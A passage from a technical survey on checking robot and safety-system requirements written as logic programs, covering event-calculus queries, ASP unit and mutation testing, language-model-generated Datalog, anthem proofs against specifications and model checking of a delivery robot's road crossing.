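Arias and colleagues use a very similar fault to explain why s(CASP) has a second kind of negation, written with a hyphen. A bus may cross a railway if no train is coming. With `not`, the bus may also cross when the train sensors are faulty and send no signal. With the hyphen, the program needs a fact or rule that positively establishes that there is no train. The second crossing program achieves the same with `clear(T)`, and its authors could equally have written `-obstacle(T) :- camera_ok(T), not detected(T).`

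### An altitude alarm

Engineers have tried this method on aircraft and hospital equipment. *Knowledge-Assisted Reasoning of Model-Augmented System Requirements with Event Calculus* (Hall, Varanasi and colleagues, 2021) applies it to an altitude alerting system at Honeywell, an aerospace company. The pilot selects an altitude, and the system must raise an alert within one second of the altitude error exceeding 200 feet. While the pilot is turning the selection knob, and for five seconds afterwards, the system treats the error as zero. The system must also start up as if the pilot were turning the knob.

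Hall and colleagues wanted to know what happens if the software restarts in flight, which radiation can cause. They made the restart an abducible event that resets the software's own fluents but not the aircraft's altitude. They also replaced the odd-looking start-up requirement with a requirement that the knob be at rest, which they thought a designer would more naturally write.

In their example, the aircraft is climbing away from the selected altitude at 10 feet per second, and the restart comes just as the error passes 200 feet. The restart switches the alert off. The alert never returns, because the rules raise it only when the error *becomes* greater than 200 feet, and the error is already above that. The query for a missed alert therefore succeeds. With the original requirement, the system treats the error as zero for five seconds after the restart. The value it uses then jumps to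 250 feet, which counts as a new crossing of the threshold, so the alert comes on.

Hall and colleagues planted the fault themselves, so this was a demonstration, although they report giving useful feedback to the company's engineering teams. The queries took 0.08 to 2.1 seconds. Clingo had produced no answer after 40 minutes and generally ran out of memory, because it had to ground the rules for a long list of separate times and altitudes.

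The paper also contains two slips of the kind its method is meant to catch. One of its queries describes a restart followed by a missed alert, so an answer would indicate a problem, but the paper treats an answer as a sign that the requirements are adequate. Anyone who runs such a query should write down beforehand which result would be alarming.

The other slip is in the printed rules for switching alerts off. One of them, `initiates(term_alerts, cap_alert_on, T)`, would switch an alert *on*, but it never applies because the event is called `term_all_alerts` elsewhere. s(CASP) would accept both names because it can't distinguish a misspelt event from a new one.

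### An overdose

A patient-controlled analgesia pump infuses a painkiller at a slow *basal* rate and delivers an extra dose, a *bolus*, when the patient presses a button. In *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus*, Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024) took the core requirements for such a pump from an open specification that other engineers had prepared at the request of the US Food and Drug Administration. They translated the requirements into the event calculus by hand, using a trajectory to represent the total amount of drug delivered.

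They began by acting out the scenarios in the specification, which covered normal use as well as faults and alarms. Of 36 variants, 12 failed, all of them fault scenarios. In one, the pump should raise an alarm after delivering too fast for 10 seconds, but the requirements in the same specification allow a full minute. Most checks took a few seconds, and the slowest took 53.

Vašíček and colleagues then wrote a query for the worst outcome, in which the patient receives more drug than the permitted maximum within a set period. In one scenario the limit was two and a half boluses in four hours, and the patient pressed the button at minutes 300, 340 and 380. The pump refused the third bolus and there was no overdose. When they moved the three presses to minutes 100, 140 and 180, s(CASP) reported an overdose.

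The cause was a missing requirement. Before granting a bolus, the pump adds up the drug delivered over the past four hours. Soon after startup, that period includes time before the pump was running, so the total is low and the pump grants the bolus. As that time drops out of the four-hour total, basal delivery replaces it and the total rises. No requirement limited basal delivery when the total passed the maximum. The people who wrote the specification confirmed that they had left this requirement out by accident.

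Vašíček and colleagues acknowledge that they had been lucky with their choice of times, as a tester might be. They therefore took an ordinary scenario with one bolus and let s(CASP) abduce the dose limit and the length of the period. In 38 minutes it found four ranges of values that allow an overdose. After they repaired the requirements, the same search ran for 48 minutes and found none. They call this result "not a sound proof", because other scenarios might lead to an overdose.

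Ideally they would also have left the times of the button presses open, as an engineer would want to do with the parcel compartment. s(CASP) can't handle this yet, because infinitely many events could occur between any two moments, and the search keeps assuming more of them without end. Running time is also a limit, since it grows exponentially with the number of button presses and similar inputs. Adding two alarms for a low drug reservoir increased one scenario's running time from 6.7 minutes to 6.3 hours, even though neither alarm went off. One workaround is to check in separate runs whether each alarm occurs and then supply the result as a fact, which cut another scenario's running time from 35 minutes to 12 seconds.

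Neither study involved delivery robots, but a delivery robot's requirements could contain the same kind of mistake. In both studies, the requirements covered the moment of a change, such as a bolus request or an altitude passing a threshold, but not what could happen afterwards. A robot that checks its battery only when it accepts a job would have the same gap. The running times are less encouraging for delivery. A robot on a busy pavement meets new people every few seconds, much more often than a patient requests a bolus, so its engineers would probably have to query short scenarios one at a time.

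### Tests with the answers written first

A *unit test* runs a small part of a program on a fixed input and compares the result with an answer that someone has written down. Amendola, Berei and colleagues (2024), in *Unit Testing in ASP Revisited*, designed a language for putting such tests inside an ASP file. The tests are comments as far as the ordinary solver is concerned, and a separate tool runs them. If "crossing" is the name of the block of crossing rules, a test for the dead camera could be:

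```
%** @test(name = "deadCamera", scope = {"crossing"},
      input = "at_kerb(2). green(2).",
      assert = {
        @trueInAtMost(number = 0, atoms = "cross(2)."),
        @trueInAtLeast(number = 1, atoms = "at_kerb(2).") }
    ) **%
```

The first assertion is that `cross(2)` is true in no stable model. The first version of the program fails it and the second version passes.

Although `at_kerb(2)` is part of the input, the second assertion guards against the constraint `:- cross(T), not camera_ok(T).`, which leaves the first version without any stable model at moment 2. With no model in which `cross(2)` could be true, the first assertion passes and only the second fails.

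To check an assertion, the tool adds a constraint to the program and calls a solver. For the first assertion above, it would add `:- not cross(2).` and look for a single stable model. This is much faster than listing and inspecting every stable model, as an older tool did. Amendola and colleagues compared the two approaches on 5,700 test runs with a limit of five minutes each. Their approach completed every run, typically in a few hundredths of a second, and their reconstruction of the older method completed 4,373.

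Their printed translation of one assertion, that certain atoms are true in all stable models, is too weak when there are several atoms, because it catches a stable model only if *all* the atoms are missing from it. A tester can avoid the problem by writing a separate assertion for each atom.

### A suite that misses the fault

Now take a tester who assumes that the camera works and writes four tests for the first crossing program:

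- at the kerb, signal green, nothing detected: the robot crosses;
- the same with an obstacle detected: it does not cross;
- at the kerb, signal red, nothing detected: it does not cross;
- signal green, but the robot not at the kerb: it does not cross.

The program passes all four. A common way to judge such a suite is *coverage*, the share of the program that the tests exercise. *On Testing Answer-Set Programs*, by Janhunen, Niemelä and colleagues, develops notions of coverage for ASP testing in which testers choose inputs according to the program's internal structure. The four tests do very well by this standard because they use both rules, and each condition succeeds in at least one test and fails in another. But coverage only concerns conditions that are in the program. The first version doesn't include `camera_ok`, so no coverage figure could show that the tests don't check it.

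*Mutation testing* is a stricter way to judge a test suite. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate change, such as a deleted condition or a swapped predicate, and runs the tests on these *mutants*. If every test passes on a mutant, either the tests are too weak to detect the change or the change doesn't affect what the program does.

Efremidis, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Coverage of Prolog Programs Using Mutation Testing*, compared code coverage with the share of mutants (copies of a program with small deliberate changes) that tests catch, using existing Prolog programs and their tests. The tests for a 107-line interpreter reached 100% coverage on every measure but caught only 88.1% of the mutants. The tests for a compiler covered 81% of clauses but caught only 52.6% of the mutants. The mutant scores somewhat understate how good the tests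 are, because some mutants behave exactly like the original, for instance when the tool reverses the order of rules that don't depend on order. A person has to examine the uncaught mutants to find out which ones matter.

Amendola and colleagues used 570 tests to check programs for three standard answer set programming (ASP) problems. They made nine faulty versions of each program, and at least one test failed for each of the 27 mutants.

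The four tests for the crossing program get a perfect mutation score, because one of them fails whenever a tool deletes either rule or any condition of the crossing rule. However, they miss the error that was in the program from the start.

Mutation testing becomes more useful once the camera is in the rules. A tool could damage the second version by replacing `camera_ok(T)` with another predicate from the program:

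```
clear(T) :- at_kerb(T), not detected(T).
```

This mutant behaves exactly like the first version, including the dead-camera fault, and passes all four tests. A tester who looks into why it survived will notice that no test depends on the camera, and can add the `deadCamera` test. Mutation testing can expose the missing test, but only after somebody has thought of the missing condition.

### How large the tests need to be

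The *small-scope hypothesis* is the idea that most mistakes show up on some small input, so testing all small inputs is better than hand-picking a few large ones. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012) tested it in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, using 20 problems from a competition for ASP solvers. They defined 20 ways to damage a program, made up to 300 damaged copies (mutants) of each program, and compared every mutant with the original on all permissible inputs up to a given size. They measured size by the number of different constants, such as the nodes and colours in a graph-colouring problem.

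| Problem | Constants allowed | Share of mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability in a graph | 1, 2, 3 | 25%, 96%, 100% |
| Graph colouring | 2, 3, 4 | 22%, 43%, 95% |
| Knight's tour | 5, 6, 7 | 0%, 77%, 78% |
| Labyrinth | 6, 7, 8 | 6%, 7%, 94% |

Many of the remaining mutants were probably equivalent to the original. When larger inputs stopped raising the detection rate, Oetsch and colleagues inspected survivors by hand and put the share of equivalent mutants as high as a third for one problem. The results support the hypothesis, but the rate sometimes jumped suddenly as inputs grew, so a tester who stops too early can miss many faults. In the labyrinth problem, stopping at seven constants would have meant running an enormous number of tests and catching almost no mutants.

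As a starting rule of thumb, Oetsch and colleagues suggest adding the number of constants in the program to the largest number of variables in any one rule, and then allowing a few more. They also proved that no general procedure can decide whether passing all tests of a given size means a program is correct, even for programs without "not". Their problems are puzzles with finite sets of objects, so the results are little help with rules about continuous time, such as those for the parcel compartment.

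The crossing program is easy to test exhaustively. Each moment is independent of the others, so each test needs to cover only one. The four possible facts (`at_kerb`, `green`, `detected` and `camera_ok`) give 16 inputs, and the first version goes wrong on only one of them, when the camera is dead at a green signal and nothing is detected. Trying all 16 would reveal the error, but a tester who took the list of facts from the first version's rules would leave out `camera_ok`, try only the eight combinations of the other three, and miss it.

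Someone also has to know the right result for every input. Oetsch and colleagues got the right results from the undamaged program, which a team writing new rules does not have. An engineer can fill in the results for 16 inputs in a few minutes, but not for the thousands that a slightly larger problem produces.

### Rules written by language models

Translating requirements into rules by hand is slow, and Vašíček (2025), in *Early Validation of High-level Requirements on Cyber-Physical Systems*, considers at least partial automation necessary before industry can use the method. Vašíček is wary of using language models to automate the translation for safety-critical systems that need certification, because the models make things up and cannot properly explain their output.

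*DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models get such rules right, using 136 tasks in Datalog, a restricted form of logic programming. The tasks came from areas such as program analysis and graph problems. Each consisted of a question in English and the names and types of the input and output relations. With only this information and one attempt per task, six models each wrote correct programs for between 43% and 66% of the tasks. With a worked example added, Claude Opus 5 had the best result, 75.7%.

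The compiler caught most of the mistakes. Across all single attempts, 27% of the programs did not compile, and another 15% ran but produced wrong results. The most common mistake was inventing a helper predicate without declaring it or giving it consistent types. Soufflé, the Datalog system in the study, rejects such programs.

ASP systems are more lenient, which can be dangerous with negation as failure. If a model wrote `not obstacel(T)` in the first crossing rule, clingo would run the program with at most a warning. The program could never derive the misspelt statement, so the condition would always hold, and the robot would cross even when its camera had detected an obstacle.

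Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, Codex with GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. An agent could run its program on one example, see the compiler error or some of the wrong results, and try again, for up to four turns. This raised the scores to 83.1% and 86.8%. Compile errors almost disappeared. Most of the remaining failures were programs that ran but expressed the wrong logic, particularly those with *recursive* rules, in which a statement depends on other instances of itself. For example, a place is reachable if it adjoins a reachable place.

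Many of these programs had passed the only test the agents could see. In an average run, Codex produced 129 programs that gave exactly the right output on the example, but about 17 of them failed on inputs that Li and colleagues had held back. For Claude Code, 15 out of 132 failed.

Li and colleagues used mutation testing to check the held-back inputs and found them imperfect. When they damaged the correct programs in three simple ways, the inputs exposed 1,440 of the 1,521 mutants, or 94.7%. For five other kinds of damage, the rate was 86.6%. Some of the undetected mutants may have been equivalent to the original programs, but a few wrong answers from the models could also have passed as correct.

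Saccon, Tikna and colleagues (2025), in *When Prolog Meets Generative Models*, worked with robots on a much smaller scale. They used language models to translate English descriptions into Prolog statements of the start and goal for two simulated robot arms that stack blocks. GPT-4 succeeded in eight scenarios out of ten, and the older GPT-3.5 and Bard in four. All three models are now old, but their most common error, putting the stacking statements in the wrong order, is instructive because a compiler would not catch it. A fact with two blocks swapped is still valid Prolog, and a planner that reasoned from it without mistakes would build the wrong tower.

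Li and colleagues could recognise a wrong program because every task came with a correct one, either from existing software or written by the researchers. An engineer who asks a language model for new crossing rules has no correct version to compare them with. Somebody has to decide what the robot should do when its camera has failed, preferably before reading the model's rules. If the same model also writes the tests, it may omit camera failure from both the rules and the tests.

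## Proving that the rules meet an independent specification

An engineer who can't list the right results for thousands of inputs may still be able to describe them all in one sentence. In the road-crossing example, the robot crosses if and only if it is at the kerb, the signal is green, the camera works and nothing is detected. Written in formal logic, this sentence becomes an *independent specification*, a second formal statement of the requirements that the logic program has to match. A computer can then try to prove that the program matches it for every permitted input, which tests cannot do when the number of inputs is unlimited.

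*ANTHEM 2.0* (Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) presents anthem, a tool for proving that programs in a subset of clingo's language meet an independent specification. Anthem translates the rules into *first-order logic*, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", and sends the resulting problems to Vampire, a program that searches for proofs.

### From "if" to "if and only if"

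The first version of the crossing program translates almost word for word:

```
forall T (at_kerb(T) and green(T) and not obstacle(T) -> cross(T)).
forall T (detected(T) -> obstacle(T)).
```

These formulas are too weak because they would still be true if the robot also crossed on red. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" allows B to be true when A is false. In the logic program, however, the robot crosses only if some rule supports it.

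Anthem restores the missing half with *Clark's completion*, which Keith Clark published in 1978. It gathers all the rules with the same head and turns "if" into "if and only if":

```
forall T (cross(T) <-> at_kerb(T) and green(T) and not obstacle(T)).
forall T (obstacle(T) <-> detected(T)).
```

If several rules have the same head, completion joins their bodies with "or". The two repaired rules for unsafe drone locations would become `unsafe(X) <-> on_fire(X) or no_fly_zone(X)`. Completion also turns negation as failure into ordinary negation, since `not obstacle(T)` is true exactly when `detected(T)` is false.

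Arithmetic complicates the translation. In a logic program, the expression `1/0` has no value and `0..9` has ten, whereas a term in first-order logic always has exactly one. Potassco, the group behind clingo, explains in anthem's manual that the translation has to allow for this, which makes some formulas much longer than the rules they come from.

### Why completion needs tight programs

Completion can also go wrong. Suppose a delivery company works out which addresses its robots can reach:

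```
reachable(X) :- depot(X).
reachable(Y) :- reachable(X), path(X,Y).
```

Two houses on an island have paths to each other but none to the depot. The computer never derives that either house is reachable if it builds up conclusions from the facts. But the completion only requires each reachable place to be a depot or to have a path from another reachable place. If both houses are reachable, each meets this requirement through the other, so the completion has a model in which the robot can reach the island.

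To rule out such circles, anthem draws an arrow from the predicate in the head of each rule to every predicate in its body. An arrow is *positive* if the body uses the predicate without "not". A program is *tight* if no chain of positive arrows leads back to where it started. Both versions of the crossing program are tight, but the address rules are not, because `reachable` has a positive arrow to itself.

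François Fages proved in 1994 that the stable models of a tight program are exactly the models of its completion. *Tight Logic Programs* (Erdem and Lifschitz, 2003) extended the result to a larger class of rules, and *Verifying Tight Logic Programs with anthem and Vampire* (Fandinno, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2020) proved a version for programs with inputs, outputs and arithmetic.

They also showed that every stable model satisfies the completion even when the program is not tight. Completion can add false models, like the reachable island, but it never excludes a real one, so any property that follows from the completion holds in every stable model. Proving a full match is riskier, because a specification that allows the same false models would appear to fit the program perfectly.

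### The crossing proof

Before anthem can compare anything, it needs a *user guide*, a file that states how people will use the program. For the crossing it could be:

```
input: at_kerb/1.
input: green/1.
input: camera_ok/1.
input: detected/1.
output: cross/1.
```

The `/1` means that the predicate takes one argument, here the moment. Any predicate missing from the list, such as `clear` or `obstacle`, is *private*, and the programmer can choose it freely. A user guide can also contain assumptions that restrict the permitted inputs. This one has none, so the program has to give the right answer for every combination of input facts. The specification goes into another file:

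```
spec: forall T (cross(T) <-> at_kerb(T) and green(T)
                and camera_ok(T) and not detected(T)).
```

For a tight program, correctness now comes down to one formula:

assumptions → (completion ↔ specification)

The second version of the crossing program has this completion:

```
forall T (cross(T) <-> at_kerb(T) and green(T) and clear(T)).
forall T (clear(T) <-> camera_ok(T) and not detected(T)).
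```

The second formula lets us replace `clear(T)` in the first with `camera_ok(T) and not detected(T)`. The result is the specification, so the second version is correct for every set of input facts, however many moments they cover.

The same substitution in the first version's completion gives:

```
forall T (cross(T) <-> at_kerb(T) and green(T) and not detected(T)).
```

Here `camera_ok(T)` is missing, so the first version does not meet the specification. At moment 2, for example, `at_kerb(2)` and `green(2)` are true, while `camera_ok(2)` and `detected(2)` are false. The completion makes `cross(2)` true, but the specification makes it false.

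Anthem would split the "if and only if" and give Vampire each half separately. The completion of the first version implies that the robot crosses whenever all four conditions hold, but not that they hold whenever the robot crosses, so the proof of that half would fail. Vampire tries to prove a statement by assuming its opposite and looking for a contradiction. With the second version, assuming that the robot crosses without a working camera leads to a contradiction in two steps. The same assumption is consistent with the first version.

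Engineers who have only part of a specification can check it in one direction. For example, they can use anthem to prove `cross(T) -> camera_ok(T)` from the program, without requiring that this formula describe everything the program does. (This direction is called "backward" in the manual and "forward" in the 2020 paper.) However, a faulty program can pass a one-way check. A program that never derives `cross(T)` passes this one. So does the first version with the added constraint `:- cross(T), not camera_ok(T).`, because it has no stable model at moment 2 and so has none that violates the property. Neither program would pass the two-way check, since the specification requires the robot to cross in some situations and the program to have an answer in all of them.

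### Comparing two programs

The specification can also be another logic program. Suppose an engineer wants to simplify the second version to a single rule:

```
cross(T) :- at_kerb(T), green(T), camera_ok(T), not detected(T).
```

Removing `clear(T)` changes the stable models, but the output is still the same for every input, so the two programs are *externally equivalent* with respect to the user guide. In *External Behavior of a Logic Program and Verification of Refactoring*, Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues (2023) define *refactoring* as replacing a program with an externally equivalent one.

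*Strong equivalence* is more demanding. Two groups of rules are strongly equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the stable models of any larger program that contains them. The single rule is not strongly equivalent to the two-rule version. If another file contains `clear(T) :- marshal_waves(T).`, a human marshal can wave the robot across under the two-rule version but not under the single rule. By contrast, `warn(T+1) :- detected(T).` and `warn(T) :- detected(T-1).` are strongly equivalent, since both give a warning one moment after a detection.

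Anthem checks strong equivalence without completion, so the programs don't have to be tight. It uses a logic with two worlds, "here" and "there", in which whatever is true here is also true there. Two programs are strongly equivalent if and only if their translations are equivalent in this logic.

| Check | What anthem compares | When an engineer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong equivalence | Two groups of rules, inside any larger program | Optimising a few rules that other files may build on |
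| External equivalence | The outputs of two complete programs for permitted inputs | Refactoring or speeding up a whole controller |
| Adherence to a specification | A program and a statement in first-order logic | Checking whether the delivery rules are right in the first place |

Proving that two programs are equivalent does not show that either one is correct. For example, a faster program that is externally equivalent to the first version of the crossing program would still send the robot out with a dead camera.

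### A missing assumption and a false one

Fandinno and colleagues give an example of two programs that look equivalent but are not. Both define who is an orphan from facts about fathers, mothers and who is living. The example's facts list Jacob and Rachel as Joseph's parents and all three as alive, but omit Jacob's and Rachel's own parents. One program therefore classifies Jacob and Rachel as orphans, while the other finds no orphans. When they added the assumption that everyone has exactly one recorded father and one recorded mother, the tool proved the programs equivalent. Fandinno and colleagues recommend trying out assumptions in this way because a puzzling difference often comes from something the programmer took for granted.

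The same technique can hide a fault at the crossing. An engineer who is puzzled that the first version fails might add this line to the user guide:

```
assumption: forall T (camera_ok(T)).
```

The first version now meets the specification. If every camera works at every moment, the condition `camera_ok(T)` makes no difference, and the two formulas agree. The proof would be valid, but the robot would still drive out in front of the van, because the proof doesn't cover moments when the camera is dead. The added line is an *environment assumption*, a statement about the world that the proof relies on but does not establish. Reviewers therefore have to read the user guide as carefully as the specification.

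### Rules that anthem can't handle

The subset of clingo's language that anthem accepts has no *aggregates*, which are expressions that count or add things up. A rule for refusing a new job when the robot already carries four parcels would normally use one. Fandinno and colleagues list counting and other aggregates among their planned extensions. *SM-based Semantics for Answer Set Programs Containing Conditional Literals and Arithmetic* (2025) provides the theory for another missing feature, conditions that contain conditions, but leaves automated verification to future work.

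Tightness is a more serious restriction for robots, because rules about persistence usually break it. Take a rule that keeps a lid locked from one moment to the next:

```
locked(T+1) :- locked(T), not opened(T).
```

`locked` has a positive arrow to itself, so the program is not tight. This cycle is harmless because each moment depends only on the one before. Fandinno, Lifschitz and Temple (2022), in *Locally Tight Programs*, showed that completion still works for many programs of this kind, but anthem cannot detect them. An engineer who has proved by hand that a program is locally tight can switch off the tightness check with `--bypass-tightness`, but anthem does not verify that proof.

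Users cannot switch off anthem's check for *private recursion*. A program has private recursion if it contains a loop of arrows, positive or not, that passes only through private predicates, or a choice rule with a private predicate in its head. The specification does not mention private predicates, so the proof has to work whatever they mean. A private loop may allow several meanings, but without private recursion the inputs and outputs determine exactly when each private predicate is true, so anthem can treat it as an ordinary named predicate.

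The event calculus rules for the parcel compartment would run into both obstacles. Whether the lid opens depends on whether the recipient counts as identified, which depends on earlier events, so `happens` and `holdsAt` form a positive loop. To use anthem, the engineers would have to declare both predicates as outputs, put outside events such as button presses into a separate input predicate, and restrict times to whole numbers. They would also have to prove local tightness by hand.

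The definition of division that Fandinno and colleagues published in 2020 mistakenly requires the remainder to be smaller than the quotient instead of the divisor, so 5/3 has no value. The 2025 paper compares the remainder with the divisor, but it still lists agreement with clingo's integer division as future work. A proof about rules that use division, perhaps to estimate how far a battery will last, may therefore not hold for what clingo computes.

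Teams that run their rules in Prolog need a different translation, because the order of Prolog rules matters and a search may never end. *Automated Theorem Proving for Prolog Verification* (2026) applies the provers Vampire and E to about 400 properties of Prolog programs, including whether the programs terminate.

### When the search for a proof fails

If Vampire proves every part of the problem, anthem reports "Success!". Otherwise it reports "Failure!", which means only that the search did not find a proof in the time allowed. The program may be wrong, an assumption may be missing, or the proof may be too hard to find without help. Showing that the program is wrong requires a counterexample like moment 2, which the engineers can look for with, for example, the abductive queries or small exhaustive tests they already have.

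More computing power is the simplest remedy, and another prover may also help. *Automated Verification of Equivalence Properties in Advanced Logic Programs*, a 2023 bachelor's thesis, compared four provers on problems that anthem generated. Vampire failed on one, CVC4 on four, Princess on seven and Zipperposition on nine.

Harder problems need *lemmas*, intermediate claims that help the prover complete the proof. In 2020, Fandinno and colleagues verified a two-line program that rounds a square root down to a whole number. They had to write thirteen lemmas and an *axiom*, a statement used without proof. The axiom expressed a case of mathematical induction, which means proving a claim for a first number and then proving that if it holds for any number from there on, it also holds for the next.

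Anthem 2.0 can prove both steps of an induction, so the user no longer has to add them as an axiom. This matters for claims about time. Fandinno and colleagues compared two programs that describe how facts persist from step to step, for any number of steps. Anthem found no proof within five minutes, but when given one inductive lemma, it found one in 7.88 seconds on eight processor cores.

A wrong lemma does little harm, because Vampire has to prove it before using it. The manual's example proof about prime numbers contains one. It defines I as the square root of N, rounded down, when I² < N ≤ (I+1)², which has the two inequality signs swapped. It then states as a lemma that every N from 0 upwards has such a root. This is false for N = 0, since no square is less than 0, so the proof as printed would stop there. The 2025 paper gives the correct condition, I² ≤ N < (I+1)².

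Proposing lemmas is therefore a relatively safe job for a language model. *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (2026) divides the work this way for a different kind of logic problem that also needs induction. It prompts a model to suggest simpler or stronger statements, which a solver then uses in the proof. Anthem's lemmas serve the same purpose, so the method should work for them too. Having a model write specifications and assumptions is riskier, because Vampire has nothing to check them against.

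### If both statements contain the same mistake

Suppose that the person who writes the specification also forgets about camera failure:

```
spec: forall T (cross(T) <-> at_kerb(T) and green(T)
                and not detected(T)).
```

The first version of the program now meets the specification, but the second does not. A team that trusted this result would deploy the first version, which is dangerous, and try to repair the second, which is safe.

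The usual reply is that two people who work separately seldom make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested a similar belief in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same requirements for a simple missile defence system, without discussing it. The programs were very reliable, and six passed all one million random tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests.

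About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, some students checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring an angle, but they only accounted for an angle of zero and forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the requirements document, which they had rewritten after other researchers found ambiguities in an earlier version.

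In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents and found the same pattern, with 429 joint failures where 115 were expected by chance. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131.

A proof of equivalence is stricter than a vote, in which two flawed programs can outvote a correct one if they fail on the same input. Two flawed statements pass an equivalence proof only if they agree on every permitted input. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two programs omitted the 180-degree case, which caused 231 failures in one and 37 in the other because the rest of their calculations differed. An attempt to prove them equivalent would have failed and exposed the fault.

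This defence is weakest against omissions. If two people both leave out `camera_ok(T)`, their formulas still match. The crossing specification also has nearly the same form as the rules, a list of conditions joined by "and", so someone who translates the same English sentence into both is likely to drop the same condition from both. Knight and Leveson similarly criticise an earlier experiment in which one person wrote the specifications in all three languages, which made their independence "syntactic only".

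In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) build two small formal languages for each task, designed so that the same specification has to take a different structure in each. A language model writes the specification in both, and the system accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. One task was to find the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. Out of 30 ordinary attempts, eight made the same mistake, allowing −1 for any list, and only five were right, so a vote would have chosen the mistake. On a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench, the specifications that passed the two-language check and allowed every correct output rejected 96.2% of buggy programs, compared with 78.3% for the best competing method.

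Engineers can get some of this benefit without new languages by having one person write the rules from a description of what the robot should do, and another write the specification from a list of ways it could hurt someone. A dead camera with a van coming is an obvious entry in that list, but it is easy to miss when working from the description.

Whoever writes the specification, whether a person or a language model, should not see the rules beforehand. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty C programs and their requirements, without mentioning the faults. Because every program was faulty, a good specification should have made verification fail. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that matched the requirements and exposed the fault. Depending on the model, between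 5% and 17% of the syntactically valid specifications let the faulty program pass, and in most of these cases the model had copied the program's wrong behaviour into the specification.

Hiding the C code made verification harder, because proofs about loops need details found only in the code. For correct programs, Wang and colleagues found that 18% of the specifications passed verification when the models were given both the requirements and the code, but only 9% when they were given the requirements and the function's name and inputs. This should be less of a problem with anthem, where a specification describes only inputs and outputs and any lemmas go into a separate file.

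The person who writes the specification does have to see the user guide, so a mistake there can also spread to the specification. An anthem specification can use only the declared inputs and outputs, and definitions built from the inputs. If the engineers compile the list of inputs from the first version's rules, the list will omit `camera_ok`, as it would in exhaustive testing, and the specification will be unable to refer to a broken camera. Someone who knows how the robot's hardware fails should therefore check the list before anyone writes the specification.

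## Verifying behaviour over time

Anthem can prove that the second version of the crossing program gives the right answer at every moment, but this does not guarantee that the parcel will arrive. If the camera fails and nobody repairs it, the robot is right to wait at the kerb at each moment, but it waits forever and never makes the delivery. To catch this kind of failure, engineers need requirements that cover a whole sequence of moments.

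### Safety and liveness

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as the robot crossing without a working camera. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the delivery of every accepted parcel.

Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel define liveness properties as those that only an infinite run can violate, in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021). A robot violates a safety property at a definite moment, and a recording up to that moment proves the violation. No recording can prove that a robot will never deliver a parcel, since it might do so a minute after the recording ends. A requirement to deliver by six o'clock is a safety property, because a recording that runs until one minute past six shows whether the robot met it.

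*Temporal logic* adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always P" means that P is true now and at every later moment, and "eventually P" means that P is true now or at some later moment. The two requirements for the robot become:

```
always (cross -> camera_ok)
always (accepted -> eventually delivered)
```

The position of a temporal operator affects what a specification requires. `always (at_kerb -> stopped)` requires the robot to be stopped whenever it is at a kerb, while `at_kerb -> always stopped` requires a robot that is at a kerb now to stay stopped forever.

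The traffic and the camera can change in different ways, so the robot has many possible futures, or *paths*. Some temporal logics therefore also have the operators "on every path" and "on some path".

### Model checking the crossing

*Model checking* means having a computer check a property against every possible execution of a system. Take a robot at the kerb with a parcel for the house opposite. To keep the example small, let the signal stay green, let a working camera detect every van, and let the robot cross in one moment. Traffic comes and goes freely. The camera can fail while the robot waits, and nobody repairs it. Under the second version of the rules, the robot and its surroundings can then be in five states:

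| State | Camera | Road | Robot | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | working | clear | crosses | 5 |
| 2 | working | van | waits | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | dead | clear | waits | 3, 4 |
| 4 | dead | van | waits | 3, 4 |
| 5 | any | any | has delivered | 5 |

The robot arrives with a working camera, so it starts in state 1 or 2. To check the safety property, the model checker works forwards:

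1. Start with states 1 and 2.
2. Add every state that the robot can reach in one step from a state already in the collection, and repeat until there is nothing new. Here this gives all five states.
3. Look for a violation in each of them.

The robot crosses only in state 1, where the camera works, so the property holds on every path of any length. Under the first version of the rules, the robot would also cross in states 3 and 4. The model checker would then report a *counterexample*, a path that breaks the property. This could be the path from state 2 to state 4, where a van is coming, the camera fails and the robot drives out.

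For the liveness property, "on every path, the robot eventually delivers", the model checker works backwards:

1. Mark state 5, where the robot has delivered.
2. Mark every state whose next states are all marked, and repeat until nothing changes.

State 1 gets a mark because it leads only to state 5. State 2 doesn't, because it can lead to itself and to the two states with a dead camera, which lead only to each other and themselves. The robot may start in state 2, so the property fails.

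A counterexample to a liveness property has to be endless, so the model checker reports a path that ends in a loop. One such path is 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on, in which the camera fails and the robot waits forever beside an empty road. Another, which an engineer thinking only about cameras might not expect, is 2, 2, 2 and so on, in which the camera works but the traffic never stops.

### "Will arrive" and "can still arrive"

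*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a model-checking tool for *behaviour trees*, which many robot developers use instead of logic programs. Software runs through the tree from the top at regular intervals, checking conditions and trying actions in a fixed order. BehaVerify translates the tree and a description of the robot's surroundings into input for nuXmv, an existing model checker.

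Their introductory example is a drone on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. It moves north, south, east or west at each step, with no rule for choosing between them, and gets a new goal whenever it reaches the old one. They checked two properties:

- The drone will always eventually reach its goal, on every path.
- Wherever the drone is, it can still reach its goal on some path.

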